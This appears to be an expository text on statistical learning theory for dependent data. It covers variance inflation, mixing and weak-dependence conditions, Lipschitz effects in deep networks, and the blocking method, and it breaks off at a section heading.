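# Variance and concentration bounds for the empirical risk of neural networks trained on dependent data

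## What is being bounded, and why does it matter that observations are dependent?

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives pairs of inputs and outputs and picks, from a set of candidate functions, one that should predict the output for new inputs. Statistical learning theory studies how much the chosen function's performance on the data at hand can differ from its performance on new data. The classical results assume that the pairs are drawn independently from one distribution. In market prices, GDP figures and weather records, however, each value depends on those before it, and there is usually only one record to learn from.

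Suppose an engineer wants to predict a city's electricity demand one hour ahead and has already removed the daily and yearly cycles from the record. Let Y_t be demand in hour t and let X_t = (Y_{t−1}, …, Y_{t−24}) be the 24 values before it. A year of data gives about 8,700 pairs (X_t, Y_t). Demand changes slowly, so neighbouring pairs are similar. The inputs X_t and X_{t+1} also share 23 of their 24 values, and would do so even if the hourly values were independent.

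Without independence, learning about the future from a single record requires some other regularity. The usual assumption is that the series is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the joint distribution of a stretch of given length does not depend on where the stretch starts. Ergodic means, roughly, that averages over a single stretch converge to expectations as the stretch grows longer.

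### Risk, empirical risk and the class of networks

A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad the prediction h(x) is when the true value is y; the squared error is one example. The risk of a predictor h is its expected loss on a fresh pair, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the n observed pairs:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X_0), Y_0)]

R_n(h) = (1/n) · (ℓ(h(X_1), Y_1) + … + ℓ(h(X_n), Y_n))

Diop and Kengne (2022), in *Statistical learning for ψ-weakly dependent processes*, use these definitions for a single trajectory of a stationary process and note that other definitions of risk are possible when data are dependent. For example, a forecaster who cares only about the next hour might prefer the expected loss given everything observed so far, whereas the risk R(h) averages over all the situations the process can produce.

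If the predictor h is chosen in advance, stationarity gives each term of the empirical risk expectation R(h), so R_n(h) is unbiased however strong the dependence is. Dependence can, however, change how widely R_n(h) varies around R(h).

The empirical risk minimiser, written ĥ below, is the predictor with the smallest R_n within some class H. Its excess risk is R(ĥ) minus the smallest risk that any predictor at all can reach. With h_H for the best predictor inside the class and h_opt for the best overall, the excess risk splits in two:

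R(ĥ) − R(h_opt) = (R(ĥ) − R(h_H)) + (R(h_H) − R(h_opt))

The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises from using finite data to choose a predictor from H. The second is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data because H may not contain the best predictor. A larger class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. Kengne (2023), in *Excess risk bound for deep learning under weak dependence*, therefore describes finding a class that is neither too large nor too small as a major concern of the theory.

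For neural networks, five numbers describe the class. A network alternates affine maps A_j(x) = W_j x + b_j with an activation function σ, such as max(x, 0), which acts on each coordinate separately:

h = A_{L+1} ∘ σ ∘ A_L ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ A_1

Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, write H(L, N, B, F, S) for the networks with at most L hidden layers, at most N units per hidden layer, and at most S nonzero parameters, whose weights and biases are at most B in absolute value and whose outputs are at most F in absolute value. A demand forecaster with 24 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 3,851 parameters. Setting S = 500 would force at least 3,351 of them to be zero, without fixing which ones. With outputs bounded by F, the squared error cannot exceed 4F² if demand also stays between −F and F.

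The weights vary continuously, so the class is infinite, and we measure its size by its covering number instead of by counting its members. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the class, where the distance between two networks is the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs. For example, constant predictors with values between −F and F need about F/ε balls. Suppose the loss changes by at most K times the change in the prediction. Then if two networks are within ε of each other, their risks differ by at most Kε, and so do their empirical risks, so the gap R − R_n differs by at most 2Kε between them. A bound on the gap at the finitely many centres of the balls therefore holds for every network in the class once we add 2Kε.

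### Why one network at a time is not enough

The gap between risk and empirical risk matters because it bounds the estimation error. Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives

R(ĥ) − R(h_H) = (R(ĥ) − R_n(ĥ)) + (R_n(ĥ) − R_n(h_H)) + (R_n(h_H) − R(h_H))

≤ sup_h |R(h) − R_n(h)| + 0 + sup_h |R(h) − R_n(h)|

= 2 · sup_h |R(h) − R_n(h)|

where the supremum runs over all h in H. The middle bracket is at most zero because ĥ has the smallest empirical risk in the class. No line here involves probability, so the argument is the same for dependent and independent data.

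The last bracket of the first line concerns h_H, which does not depend on the sample, so a bound for one fixed network is enough. The first bracket is harder because such a bound does not apply to ĥ. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the bound treats the network as fixed and the dataset as random, but fixing ĥ also fixes the dataset that produced it. Each network has its own small set of datasets on which its empirical risk is far below its true risk. Because training minimizes empirical risk, it tends to select networks for which the given dataset is in that set.

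*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives an example of this failure. The task is to predict from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the hypothesis class contains all 2^(2n) possible assignments, and the sample consists of n random draws. Some assignment in the class fits the sample perfectly, so the empirical risk of ĥ is zero. Yet at least half of the students are not in the sample, and ĥ can only guess for them, so its risk is at least 1/4.

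The remedy is to bound the gap for all candidates at once. If the bound for each of M candidates fails with probability at most δ/M, then the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. This step, the union bound, does not require independence either. For an infinite class, the centres of a cover replace the M candidates.

### What independence buys

What remains is the bound for a single network. Take losses between 0 and 1 and a network h chosen before the data. If the n losses are independent, Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

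R(h) − R_n(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance v of a single loss. With the same probability,

R(h) − R_n(h) ≤ √( 2v · ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states both bounds in this form and calls the second Bennett's inequality. Hoeffding's bound is the same for every network, while Bernstein's shrinks as v decreases, leaving only the term of order 1/n at v = 0. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the two bounds compare as follows.

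| Variance v | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Hoeffding divided by Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (largest possible) | 0.0387 | 0.0397 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.0387 | 0.0087 | 4.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0387 | 0.0018 | 22 |
| 0 | 0.0387 | 0.0010 | 39 |

The variance in the second row is realistic, since a classifier that errs on one case in a hundred has a 0–1 loss with variance 0.0099. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 19,600 observations to give the bound of 0.0087 that Bernstein's gives with 1,000. At the largest variance, Bernstein's bound is slightly looser than Hoeffding's because of its extra term.

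The difference is greater for large deviations. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, consider independent variables that equal 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each and are otherwise zero, so their variance is p. For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the upper bound on the probability that the sum is 50 or more from zero is 0.57 by Hoeffding's inequality and less than 10^(−20) by Bernstein's.

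In practice v is unknown, so Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance, which makes the constants larger. In the second row, a sample variance of 0.01 would give a bound of 0.017, still less than half of Hoeffding's value. Their result also assumes independence.

The union bound adds little to these widths. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), and Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the added log M to learning which of M predictors is best. With a million predictors, Hoeffding's width grows from 0.039 to 0.092. In the birthday example, M grows exponentially with n, so the bound stays above 0.8 for every sample size.

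Both inequalities have the same proof up to one estimate. Let U_i be R(h) minus the i-th loss, so that the U_i have mean zero. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of the sum gives

P(U_1 + … + U_n ≥ nε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λU_1) · … · e^(λU_n)]

Independence now enters, and it enters only here: the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations,

E[e^(λU_1) · … · e^(λU_n)] = E[e^(λU_1)] · … · E[e^(λU_n)]

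The function λ ↦ E[e^(λU)] is the moment generating function of U, so this step factorises the moment generating function of the sum. Each factor then needs its own bound. Hoeffding's argument uses only the range of the loss and gives e^(λ²/8). Bernstein's uses the variance and gives exp(λ²v / (2(1 − λ/3))) for λ below 3. Choosing the λ that minimises the resulting bound finishes the proof. In Hoeffding's case, λ = 4ε gives the tail bound e^(−2nε²).

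Seldin warns that without independence the proof breaks down and the conclusion can fail. If the expectation of the product does not factorise, the best general bound on it for n losses with the same distribution is E[e^(nλU_1)], which is at most e^(n²λ²/8). Choosing the best λ then gives e^(−2ε²), which does not depend on the sample size. For example, if a fair coin is tossed once and the result is recorded n times, the average is either 0 or 1, so it is always 1/2 away from its expectation, whatever n is. Ergodicity rules this series out, but it gives no rate at which averages converge, so it cannot repair the proof.

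All the other steps from empirical risk to estimation error still hold when observations are dependent. So, as Kengne and Wade observe, the convergence rates of trained networks depend mainly on which concentration inequality (a bound of the Hoeffding or Bernstein kind) the data satisfy. Conditions such as mixing and weak dependence limit how strongly distant parts of a series influence each other, which makes it possible to recover a weaker form of such an inequality.

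### When each observation comes k times

A range of cases falls between independence and the single coin, where n observations count for fewer than n independent ones. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) gives the example of environmental and geospatial data, where neighbouring measurements often carry much less information than the same number of independent measurements would. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a medical example of 600 short segments of brain recordings in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group. The usual correction divides 600 by 1 + 19 × 0.6, which gives an effective sample size of about 48.

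If that correlation is one, the segments within a group are copies. More generally, if a series consists of independent pairs, each repeated k times in a row, the empirical risk over n observations is the average of n/k independent losses. (A random starting point within the first run makes the series stationary, and the incomplete runs at either end do not matter here.) The variance of the empirical risk is kv/n, compared with v/n for independent data. In the proof, only n/k factors remain, each the moment generating function of a variable with k times the range, and Hoeffding's tail bound becomes e^(−2nε²/k).

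With n = 1,000 and k = 20, there are 50 distinct observations. Hoeffding's width rises from 0.039 to 0.173, a factor of √20. For v = 0.01, Bernstein's width rises from 0.0087 to 0.055, a factor of more than 6, because its second term grows by a factor of 20.

The missing 950 observations contain no new information, so a better inequality could not recover them. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this series as the worst case, corresponding to a convergence rate with n/k in place of n.

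## How much does dependence inflate the variance of the average loss?

When every observation appears k times in a row, the variance of the average loss is k times as large as for the same number of independent observations. Electricity demand in neighbouring hours is similar but not identical, so we have to calculate the inflation from the covariances between losses at different times.

### From covariances to an effective sample size

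Fix a predictor h before seeing the data, write ξ_t for its loss at time t, and let c(k) be the covariance of ξ_t and ξ_{t+k}. Stationarity makes c(k) the same for every t. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs of its terms. In n of these pairs both terms are the same, and in 2(n − k) of them the terms are k steps apart, so

Var(ξ_1 + … + ξ_n) = n·c(0) + 2·[(n − 1)·c(1) + (n − 2)·c(2) + … + 1·c(n − 1)]

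Dividing by n gives each c(k) the weight 2(1 − k/n), which tends to 2 as n grows. If the absolute values |c(k)| have a finite sum, the variance of the sum divided by n therefore converges to the long-run variance

σ² = c(0) + 2·(c(1) + c(2) + c(3) + …)

and the average loss R_n(h) has variance close to σ²/n. For independent data it would be c(0)/n. The ratio σ²/c(0) is the inflation factor, and n divided by this ratio is the effective sample size as far as the variance is concerned.

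A common pattern is geometric decay, c(k) = r^k·c(0). Suppose a forecaster goes through good spells, with loss 0, and bad spells, with loss 1, and each spell ends with probability 0.05 at every step. The losses then have exactly this pattern with r = 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. Summing the geometric series gives

σ²/c(0) = 1 + 2·(r + r² + r³ + …) = 1 + 2r/(1 − r) = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

For r = 0.9 the factor is 19, so 10,000 observations count as about 526 independent ones. (The exact variance of the sum is 189,820·c(0) instead of 190,000·c(0), because distant lags have fewer pairs.) A year of hourly demand, with about 8,700 pairs, would count as about 460. The factor rises steeply as r approaches one, from 3 at r = 0.5 to 39 at r = 0.95 and 199 at r = 0.99. Negative correlation reduces the variance, and at r = −0.5 the average loss has a third of the variance it would have with independent data.

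These are covariances of losses, which can be much smaller than those of the data. Take Y_t = 0.9·Y_{t−1} + w_t with independent Gaussian noise w_t, and measure the squared error of three predictors:

| Prediction of Y_t | Squared error at time t | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9·Y_{t−1} (the best possible) | w_t² | 1 |
| Y_{t−1} (no change) | (w_t − 0.1·Y_{t−1})² | 1.03 |
| 0 (the long-run mean) | Y_t² | 9.5 |

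The best predictor has independent losses even though the series is strongly correlated. For the constant predictor, the correlation between two losses is the square of the correlation between the corresponding values of the series. A bound for a whole class of networks must also hold for the bad predictors, so it needs a condition on the data that limits c(k) for all of them at once.

### Mixing coefficients

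Mixing conditions compare the past, meaning everything that the observations up to time 0 determine, with the future from time k onwards. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, gives these definitions, here for a stationary series:

α(k) = sup |P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)|

φ(k) = sup |P(B given A) − P(B)|

β(k) = sup ½ · Σ_i Σ_j |P(A_i and B_j) − P(A_i)·P(B_j)|

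ρ(k) = sup |correlation of f and g|

A is any past event (with positive probability for φ), and B is any future event. In the definition of β, the A_i divide all possible pasts into finitely many cases, and the B_j do the same for the future. In the definition of ρ, f is any function of the past and g is any function of the future, both with finite variance. A series is α-mixing, or "strong mixing", if α(k) tends to zero as k grows, and β-, φ- and ρ-mixing are defined in the same way.

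*Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning* (Deb and Mukherjee, 2024) equivalently defines β(k) as the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Knowing the past changes the probabilities of future events, and each possible past has a largest such change. β(k) is the average of this largest change over all pasts, and φ(k) is its worst case.

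In the example of good and bad spells all four are easy to compute, because for a Markov chain only the states at times 0 and k matter. They are α(k) = r^k/4, β(k) = φ(k) = r^k/2 and ρ(k) = r^k. In general, Bradley lists the inequalities

2α(k) ≤ β(k) ≤ φ(k) and 4α(k) ≤ ρ(k) ≤ 2·√φ(k)

So φ-mixing implies β-mixing and ρ-mixing, and either of these implies α-mixing. No other implication holds among the four.

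The Gaussian autoregression above is β-mixing and ρ-mixing at an exponential rate, but φ(k) = 1 for every k. For any k, a large enough Y_0 makes Y_k almost certainly large as well. Such values of Y_0 are so rare that they hardly affect β(k), which averages over the past, but they determine φ(k), which takes the worst case.

The second example is a series made of independent runs. Each run has a random length J, equal to j with probability 2^(−j), and every observation in the run has the value J. Long runs are exponentially rare, and the series is β-mixing at an exponential rate. An observation with the value j sits in a run of length j, so for any fixed k, the observation k steps later is almost always in the same run when j is large. The correlation between the indicators of the value j at times 0 and k therefore tends to one as j grows, so ρ(k) = 1 for every k and the series is not ρ-mixing.

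Many standard models satisfy some version of these conditions. A stationary Markov chain with finitely many states satisfies all four at an exponential rate if it is irreducible and aperiodic (it can reach every state and does not cycle). With countably many states, these properties still guarantee β-mixing, though possibly at a slow rate. For general chains, Bradley reports that exponential β-mixing is equivalent to geometric ergodicity, which means that the chain's distribution approaches its stationary distribution exponentially fast from almost every starting state, with a constant that may depend on that state. If the same constant works for every starting state, the chain is φ-mixing. For an ergodic and aperiodic chain, φ-mixing is equivalent to Doeblin's condition, which says roughly that after some fixed number of steps the chain cannot be almost certain to land in a set of very small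 probability.

### Variance bounds under mixing

The loss at time t is a function of the pair (X_t, Y_t), so every event defined by the losses is also an event defined by the data. The mixing coefficients of the losses therefore cannot exceed those of the data, whatever the network's depth or weights.

To get from probabilities to covariances, let f be a function of the past and g a function of the future, both with values between −1 and 1. The covariance is linear in f and linear in g, so it is largest when both functions take only the values −1 and 1. Then f = 2·1_A − 1 and g = 2·1_B − 1 for some events A and B, and Cov(f, g) = 4·(P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)), which is at most 4α(k). For losses between −M and M this gives |c(k)| ≤ 4M²·α(k). Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio (2009), in *Bernstein inequality and moderate deviations under strong mixing conditions*, insert this inequality into the formula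 for the variance of a sum and obtain

Var(ξ_1 + … + ξ_n) ≤ n·M²·(1 + 8·Σ_k α(k))

with the sum running over k ≥ 1. In the example of good and bad spells, M = 1 and the bound is 19n for r = 0.9. The true value is 19n/4. The missing factor of four comes from the range of the losses: a loss between 0 and M stays within M/2 of the midpoint, and subtracting a constant does not change a covariance. With M/2 in place of M, the bound is exact in this example.

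The inequalities between the coefficients give similar bounds for the other conditions.

| Condition | Bound on the covariance at lag k | Bound on the variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| α-mixing | 4M²·α(k) | n·M²·(1 + 8·Σ α(k)) |
| β-mixing | 2M²·β(k) | n·M²·(1 + 4·Σ β(k)) |
| φ-mixing | 2·√φ(k)·c(0) | n·c(0)·(1 + 4·Σ √φ(k)) |
| ρ-mixing | ρ(k)·c(0) | n·c(0)·(1 + 2·Σ ρ(k)) |

Each bound in the last two rows is a fixed multiple of c(0), the variance of a single loss, and does not depend on the range M. The bounds for α-mixing and β-mixing do not shrink when c(0) does.

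Overlapping inputs add to the constant. The demand forecaster uses the previous 24 values, so losses k steps apart involve stretches of the demand series that are only k − 24 steps apart. For the first 24 lags, the stretches share values or touch, and the general limit α(k) ≤ 1/4 may be the best bound available. These lags alone can add 8 × 24/4 = 48 to the bracket in the first row, before counting any dependence in demand itself.

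### When the variance grows faster than n

All four bounds require the coefficients (or, for φ, their square roots) to have a finite sum. Exponential decay is sufficient, as is decay like k^(−b) with b > 1 for α, β and ρ. When the coefficients β(k) have an infinite sum, Deb and Mukherjee call this long-range dependence, and they cite stationary β-mixing series for which the variance of the sum of the first n terms, divided by n, tends to infinity.

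If c(k) behaves like k^(−b) with b between 0 and 1, the terms (n − k)·c(k) in the covariance formula add up to something of order n^(2−b), so the variance of the average loss is of order n^(−b). At b = 1, the variance of the summed losses grows like n·log n. If c(k) = c(0)/√(1 + k), which corresponds to b = 1/2, then 10,000 observations count as 38 independent ones, and 40,000 count as 76. Four times as much data only doubles the effective sample size, so the inflation factor grows with n.

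When the sum of coefficients is infinite, this behaviour can occur but need not occur for every predictor. In the autoregression above, the best predictor has independent losses because only the noise remains in its errors, and the same can happen in a series with much longer memory. Whether long-range dependence also slows learning over a large class depends on how large the class is.

### Functions with a small second moment

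Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's only when the variance is small, and for dependent data the relevant variance is the long-run variance. Suppose a loss, or a difference between two losses, lies between −M and M and has a small second moment v. The bound n·M²·(1 + 8·Σ α(k)) does not depend on v, so it cannot show that a small v gives a small long-run variance.

The remedy is to use a second inequality alongside it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |c(k)| is at most c(0), which is at most v. Taking the smaller of the two bounds at each lag gives

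σ² ≤ v + 2·Σ_k min(v, 4M²·α(k))

At short lags v is the smaller number, and at long lags the mixing bound takes over. If α(k) ≤ e^(−ak), the change happens at lag k* = ln(4M²/v)/a. The lags before k* contribute at most v each, and the lags after it form a geometric series that starts no higher than v. Hence

σ² ≤ v·(1 + 2k* + 2/(1 − e^(−a)))

which is of order v·log(M²/v) for small v. With M = 1 and a = 0.1, the sum of minima gives σ² ≤ 1.40 for v = 0.01 and σ² ≤ 0.023 for v = 0.0001. When the second moment falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the long-run variance falls by a factor of 60. The simple bound stays at 77 in both cases.

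Merlevède and colleagues quote a refinement by Rio that also uses the shape of the loss distribution. If that distribution is continuous, lag k contributes at most four times the part of the second moment that comes from the top fraction 2α(k) of values. That part is at most v and at most 2α(k)·M², so the refinement is never much worse than the sum of minima, and it is much better when large losses are rare.

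The series of runs with random lengths shows that a sharper proof could not remove the logarithm. Runs have length 2 on average, so the indicator of the value j has second moment v = j·2^(−j)/2. Whenever the value j occurs, it occurs j times in a row, which inflates the variance by a factor of about j, or roughly log₂(1/v). For j = 10, the second moment is 0.0049 and the inflation factor is 10.0. So exponential β-mixing alone does not guarantee a long-run variance bound proportional to v. The last row of the table gives such a bound under ρ-mixing with summable coefficients.

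The rate of mixing affects the bound more than the logarithm does. If α(k) decays only like k^(−2) and M = 1, the sum of minima is of order √v, so lowering v by a factor of 100 lowers the bound by a factor of only about 10.

### A process that forgets without mixing

Some series lose the influence of the past and yet satisfy none of these conditions. Doukhan and Neumann (2008), in *The notion of ψ-weak dependence and its applications to bootstrapping time series*, give as their simplest example an autoregression whose coefficient is at most 1/2 in absolute value and whose noise is −1 or 1 with equal probability. With coefficient 1/2, and rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, the process is

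X_t = (X_{t−1} + b_t)/2

where the b_t are independent fair bits. In binary notation, halving a number moves its digits one place to the right, and the new bit fills the free place. So X_t = 0.b_t b_{t−1} b_{t−2}…, and X_t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its digits are a complete record of the past. The event that b_0 equals 1 is an event about X_0, and it is also an event about X_k, since b_0 is the digit of X_k in position k + 1. Hence α(k) ≥ 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for every k. This is the largest value that α can take, the same as for a single coin toss recorded over and over.

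Still, old bits hardly affect the value of X_k. To measure this, run a second copy X′ of the process from an independent starting point X′_0 and give both copies the same bits after time 0. Every step halves the distance between them, so |X_k − X′_k| = 2^(−k)·|X_0 − X′_0|. The second copy is independent of the past of the first. For a function g of that past with values between −1 and 1, this gives

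|Cov(g, f(X_k))| = |E[g·(f(X_k) − f(X′_k))]| ≤ Lip(f)·2^(−k)/3

Here Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest ratio of a change in f to the corresponding change in its argument. The factor 1/3 is the average distance between two independent uniform points. The covariance falls exponentially as long as Lip(f) is not too large.

ψ-weak dependence turns this into a general condition. Let g₁ be a function of u past values and g₂ a function of v future values, both between −1 and 1, with a gap of at least k between past and future. The series is ψ-weakly dependent if

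|Cov(g₁, g₂)| ≤ ψ(Lip(g₁), Lip(g₂), u, v)·ε(k)

for a fixed function ψ and coefficients ε(k) that tend to zero. The common choices of ψ are v·Lip(g₂), called θ-weak dependence; u·Lip(g₁) + v·Lip(g₂), called η; the product u·v·Lip(g₁)·Lip(g₂), called κ; and the sum of the η and κ expressions, called λ. The process of binary digits is θ-weakly dependent with ε(k) = 2^(−k)/3.

For bounded data, α-mixing implies θ-weak dependence. If all values lie within a distance D of each other, g₂ varies by at most v·Lip(g₂)·D, so it differs from some constant by at most half that amount. The α-mixing inequality then bounds the covariance by 2D·α(k)·v·Lip(g₂). The binary digits are a counterexample to the converse.

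Doukhan and Neumann list many models that satisfy a version of the condition. The list includes Gaussian processes whose covariances tend to zero. It also includes ARMA models (which combine past values and past noise linearly), GARCH models of changing volatility and various bilinear models, all under conditions on their coefficients. The proof for autoregressions is the coupling argument above, in which two copies receive the same noise and the effect of their different starting points shrinks to zero.

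Non-mixing series also arise in practice. The bootstrap for time series generates artificial data by drawing noise from the finitely many residuals of a fitted autoregression. Because this noise is discrete, as in the binary example, the usual proofs of mixing fail. Linear processes with rapidly decaying coefficients are α-mixing if the noise has a sufficiently smooth density.

For weakly dependent data, Diop and Kengne state the variance bound

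Var(ξ_1 + … + ξ_n) ≤ 2n·M²·Ψ(1,1)·L_1

where L_1 is at least the sum of the coefficients ε(0) + ε(1) + …, and Ψ(1,1) is 2 for θ and η, 1 for κ and 3/2 for λ. The derivation is again the covariance formula, now with |c(k)| ≤ M²·Ψ(1,1)·ε(k).

### Can the constant stay fixed as networks grow?

The bound of Diop and Kengne contains no Lipschitz constant, although weak dependence controls covariances only through Lipschitz constants. In their proof, they note that the loss, as a function of the data, has a Lipschitz constant Λ of at most K_ℓ·(K_H + 1), where K_ℓ comes from the loss function and K_H from the predictors. They then apply a theorem of Doukhan and Neumann whose assumptions contain separate constants, K for the size of the covariances and M for the size of the variables, and set K = M. But the definition of θ-weak dependence gives |c(k)| ≤ M·Λ·ε(k), so K² = M·Λ/2. The printed bound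 follows if Λ is at most 2M. If Λ is larger, the bound needs the extra factor Λ/(2M), or L_1 has to come from the coefficients of the losses instead of those of the data.

For neural networks, Λ can be very large. If the activation function does not increase distances, each layer after the first, including the output layer, can multiply them by up to N·B, where N is the width and B is the largest weight. A network with L hidden layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most B·(NB)^L, where the distance between inputs is the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates. For the demand forecaster with two hidden layers of 50 units and weights of at most 1, this bound is 2,500. With ten hidden layers of the same width, it is about 10^17. Limiting the outputs to the range from −F to F does not prevent this, because a function can be steep even within a small range.

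An example with binary digits shows that the effect on the variance is real. Let m be odd, and consider a network that outputs 1 if most of the first m binary digits of X_t are ones and 0 otherwise. A few units per digit are enough to build it. Each stage takes a number x between 0 and 1, finds its first digit b by checking whether x is at least 1/2, adds b to a running count, and passes 2x − b to the next stage. After m stages, the network compares the count with m/2. Because the activation function is continuous, each check is a steep ramp instead of a jump, and it fails only when x is very close to 1/2. Steeper ramps make the effect of these errors on the variance as small as desired. The depth is proportional to m. The Lipschitz constant is of order 2^m or more because, for m ≥ 3, the m-digit numbers 0.0111…1 and 0.1000…0 have different majorities but differ by only 2^(−m).

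If Y_t is always 0 and the loss is the absolute error, the loss equals the network's output. Its value at time t is the majority among the m most recent bits. Two losses k steps apart share m − k of these bits, so they remain correlated until k reaches m. For large m, the normal approximation gives c(k) ≈ arcsin(1 − k/m)/(2π), and summing over k gives

σ² ≈ m·(1/2 − 1/π) ≈ 0.18·m

The variance of the sum of the losses grows like 0.18·m·n, or about 18n for m = 101, although every loss lies between 0 and 1. The data have L_1 = 2/3, so the bound without a Lipschitz constant would be 2 × 2 × (2/3)·n, or about 2.7n.

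The long-run variance nevertheless grows much more slowly than the Lipschitz constant Λ. A loss between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so |c(k)| never exceeds 1/4. For the binary digits, |c(k)| is also at most Λ·2^(−k)/6, where 1/6 replaces 1/3 because the loss stays within 1/2 of its midpoint. The second bound becomes the smaller one after about log₂ Λ lags, so the long-run variance is at most about (1/2)·log₂ Λ plus a constant. With Λ = 2^m this is m/2, within a factor of three of what the majority network reaches. So under exponential weak dependence, a Lipschitz constant that is exponential in the depth inflates the variance by at most a factor proportional to the depth.

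This argument gives a much weaker bound when dependence decays more slowly. If ε(k) falls like k^(−γ), the Lipschitz bound becomes useful only after about Λ^(1/γ) lags, and the bound on the long-run variance grows like Λ^(1/γ). If Λ is exponentially large, so is the variance bound. The argument therefore does not rule out a variance that large under power-law decay, though it also does not show that any network attains it.

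These two cases bear directly on the variance constants in the literature on deep learning. Kengne and Wade (2023), in *Deep learning for ψ-weakly dependent processes*, assume weak dependence with ε(k) of order k^(−γ) for some γ > 3 and use the bound

Var(ξ_1 + … + ξ_n) ≤ C·n

with one constant C for every network in the class. For a fixed class this is consistent with the majority example, since the depth and the weights are bounded and Λ has a largest value. But C then depends on the class. If the class contains the majority network for m digits, C has to be at least about 0.18·m.

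Kengne lets the class grow with the sample size n. The depth is of order log n, the largest weight grows like a power of n, and the variance constant, C_{n,1}, may vary with n. For the process of binary digits, C_{n,1} must grow at least like log n, because a class with depth of order log n can contain majority networks for a number of digits proportional to log n. The logarithm of Λ is at most of order (log n)², and under exponential weak dependence C_{n,1} is too.

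Kengne's convergence rate still holds if the variance constant C_{n,1} grows like a power of log n. The rate is close to n^(−1/p) for any p > 2 + d/s, where d is the number of inputs and s measures how smooth the best predictor is. Kengne takes the estimation error from the theorem of Kengne and Wade, which requires a sample size that increases with C_{n,1}. That requirement is met for large n if C_{n,1} grows no faster than n^κ for some κ below 1 − (2 + d/s)/p, and any power of log n satisfies this condition.

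Kengne's theorem, however, assumes only the power-law rate with γ > 3 and does not restrict how fast C_{n,1} may grow. If Λ is as large as exp(const·(log n)²), the bound of order Λ^(1/γ) grows faster than every power of n. It is then worse than the variance bound n²·M², which holds without any assumption on dependence. Reaching the stated rate for such data requires a separate limit on C_{n,1} or on the Lipschitz constants of the networks. Strong mixing with summable coefficients gives the limit M²·(1 + 8·Σ α(k)), which holds for networks of any depth whose losses lie between −M and M.

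## How does cutting a series into blocks make tools for independent data usable?

Chebyshev's inequality turns a bound on the variance of the average loss into the tail bound σ²/(nε²), which falls too slowly as ε grows to control a large class of networks. For the good and bad spells with r = 0.9, the long-run variance is 4.75. With 10,000 observations, a union bound over a million networks and a total failure probability of 0.05 would require a width ε of 97, although the losses lie between 0 and 1. Exponential bounds avoid this problem, but their proof needs the moment generating function of the sum to factorise. Blocking makes use of the fact that it nearly factorises for stretches of the series that lie far apart, though not for neighbouring losses.

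### The construction

Suppose n = 2mk. Cut the series into 2m blocks of k consecutive observations and keep the odd-numbered blocks, so that k unused observations lie between each kept block and the next. Then treat the even-numbered blocks separately in the same way. The gap R(h) − R_n(h) is the average of the gap on the odd blocks and the gap on the even blocks, so it can reach ε only if at least one of them does. Under stationarity both have the same distribution, and hence

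P(R(h) − R_n(h) ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · P(gap on the odd blocks ≥ ε)

The next step replaces the odd blocks with independent copies, using a lemma that Berbee proved in 1979. *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples* (Barrera and Gobet, 2021) states the lemma as follows. For any random V and W, there is a W* that has the same distribution as W, is independent of V, and differs from W with probability exactly β(V, W), the β-mixing coefficient between V and W. If V is all the earlier kept blocks and W is the next one, this probability is at most β(k).

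For the good and bad spells, we can construct the copy explicitly. Let V be the state at some time and W the state k steps later, where a new block begins. W equals V with probability (1 + r^k)/2. When they are equal, we switch W to the other state with probability r^k/(1 + r^k), and after a switch we redraw the rest of the block starting from the new state. The resulting first state equals V with probability 1/2, whatever V is, so it is independent of V. A switch happens with probability r^k/2, which is β(k).

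To make all m blocks independent, Barrera and Gobet start with the last block and work backwards. The copies already made are independent of the original blocks that remain, so they do not raise the cost of the next replacement. After m − 1 replacements, the probability that any block differs from its original is at most (m − 1)·β(k). *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2026) uses the lemma in nearly the same form, with m in place of m − 1. Counting both halves of the series,

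P(R(h) − R_n(h) ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · P*(gap ≥ ε) + 2(m − 1)·β(k)

where P* is the probability for m independent blocks. Any inequality for independent variables now applies to the first term, with the block averages as the variables.

Replacing the original blocks with independent ones changes the data but not the networks. *A Doeblin-Anchored Contrastive Chart for Learning Markov Transition Kernels* (2026) notes for its own class of candidates that if no block differs from its replacement, the empirical risks on the original and independent blocks agree for all candidates simultaneously. A bound for a whole class therefore includes the term 2(m − 1)·β(k) only once, and the covering number multiplies only the first term.

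### From Bernstein to learning theory

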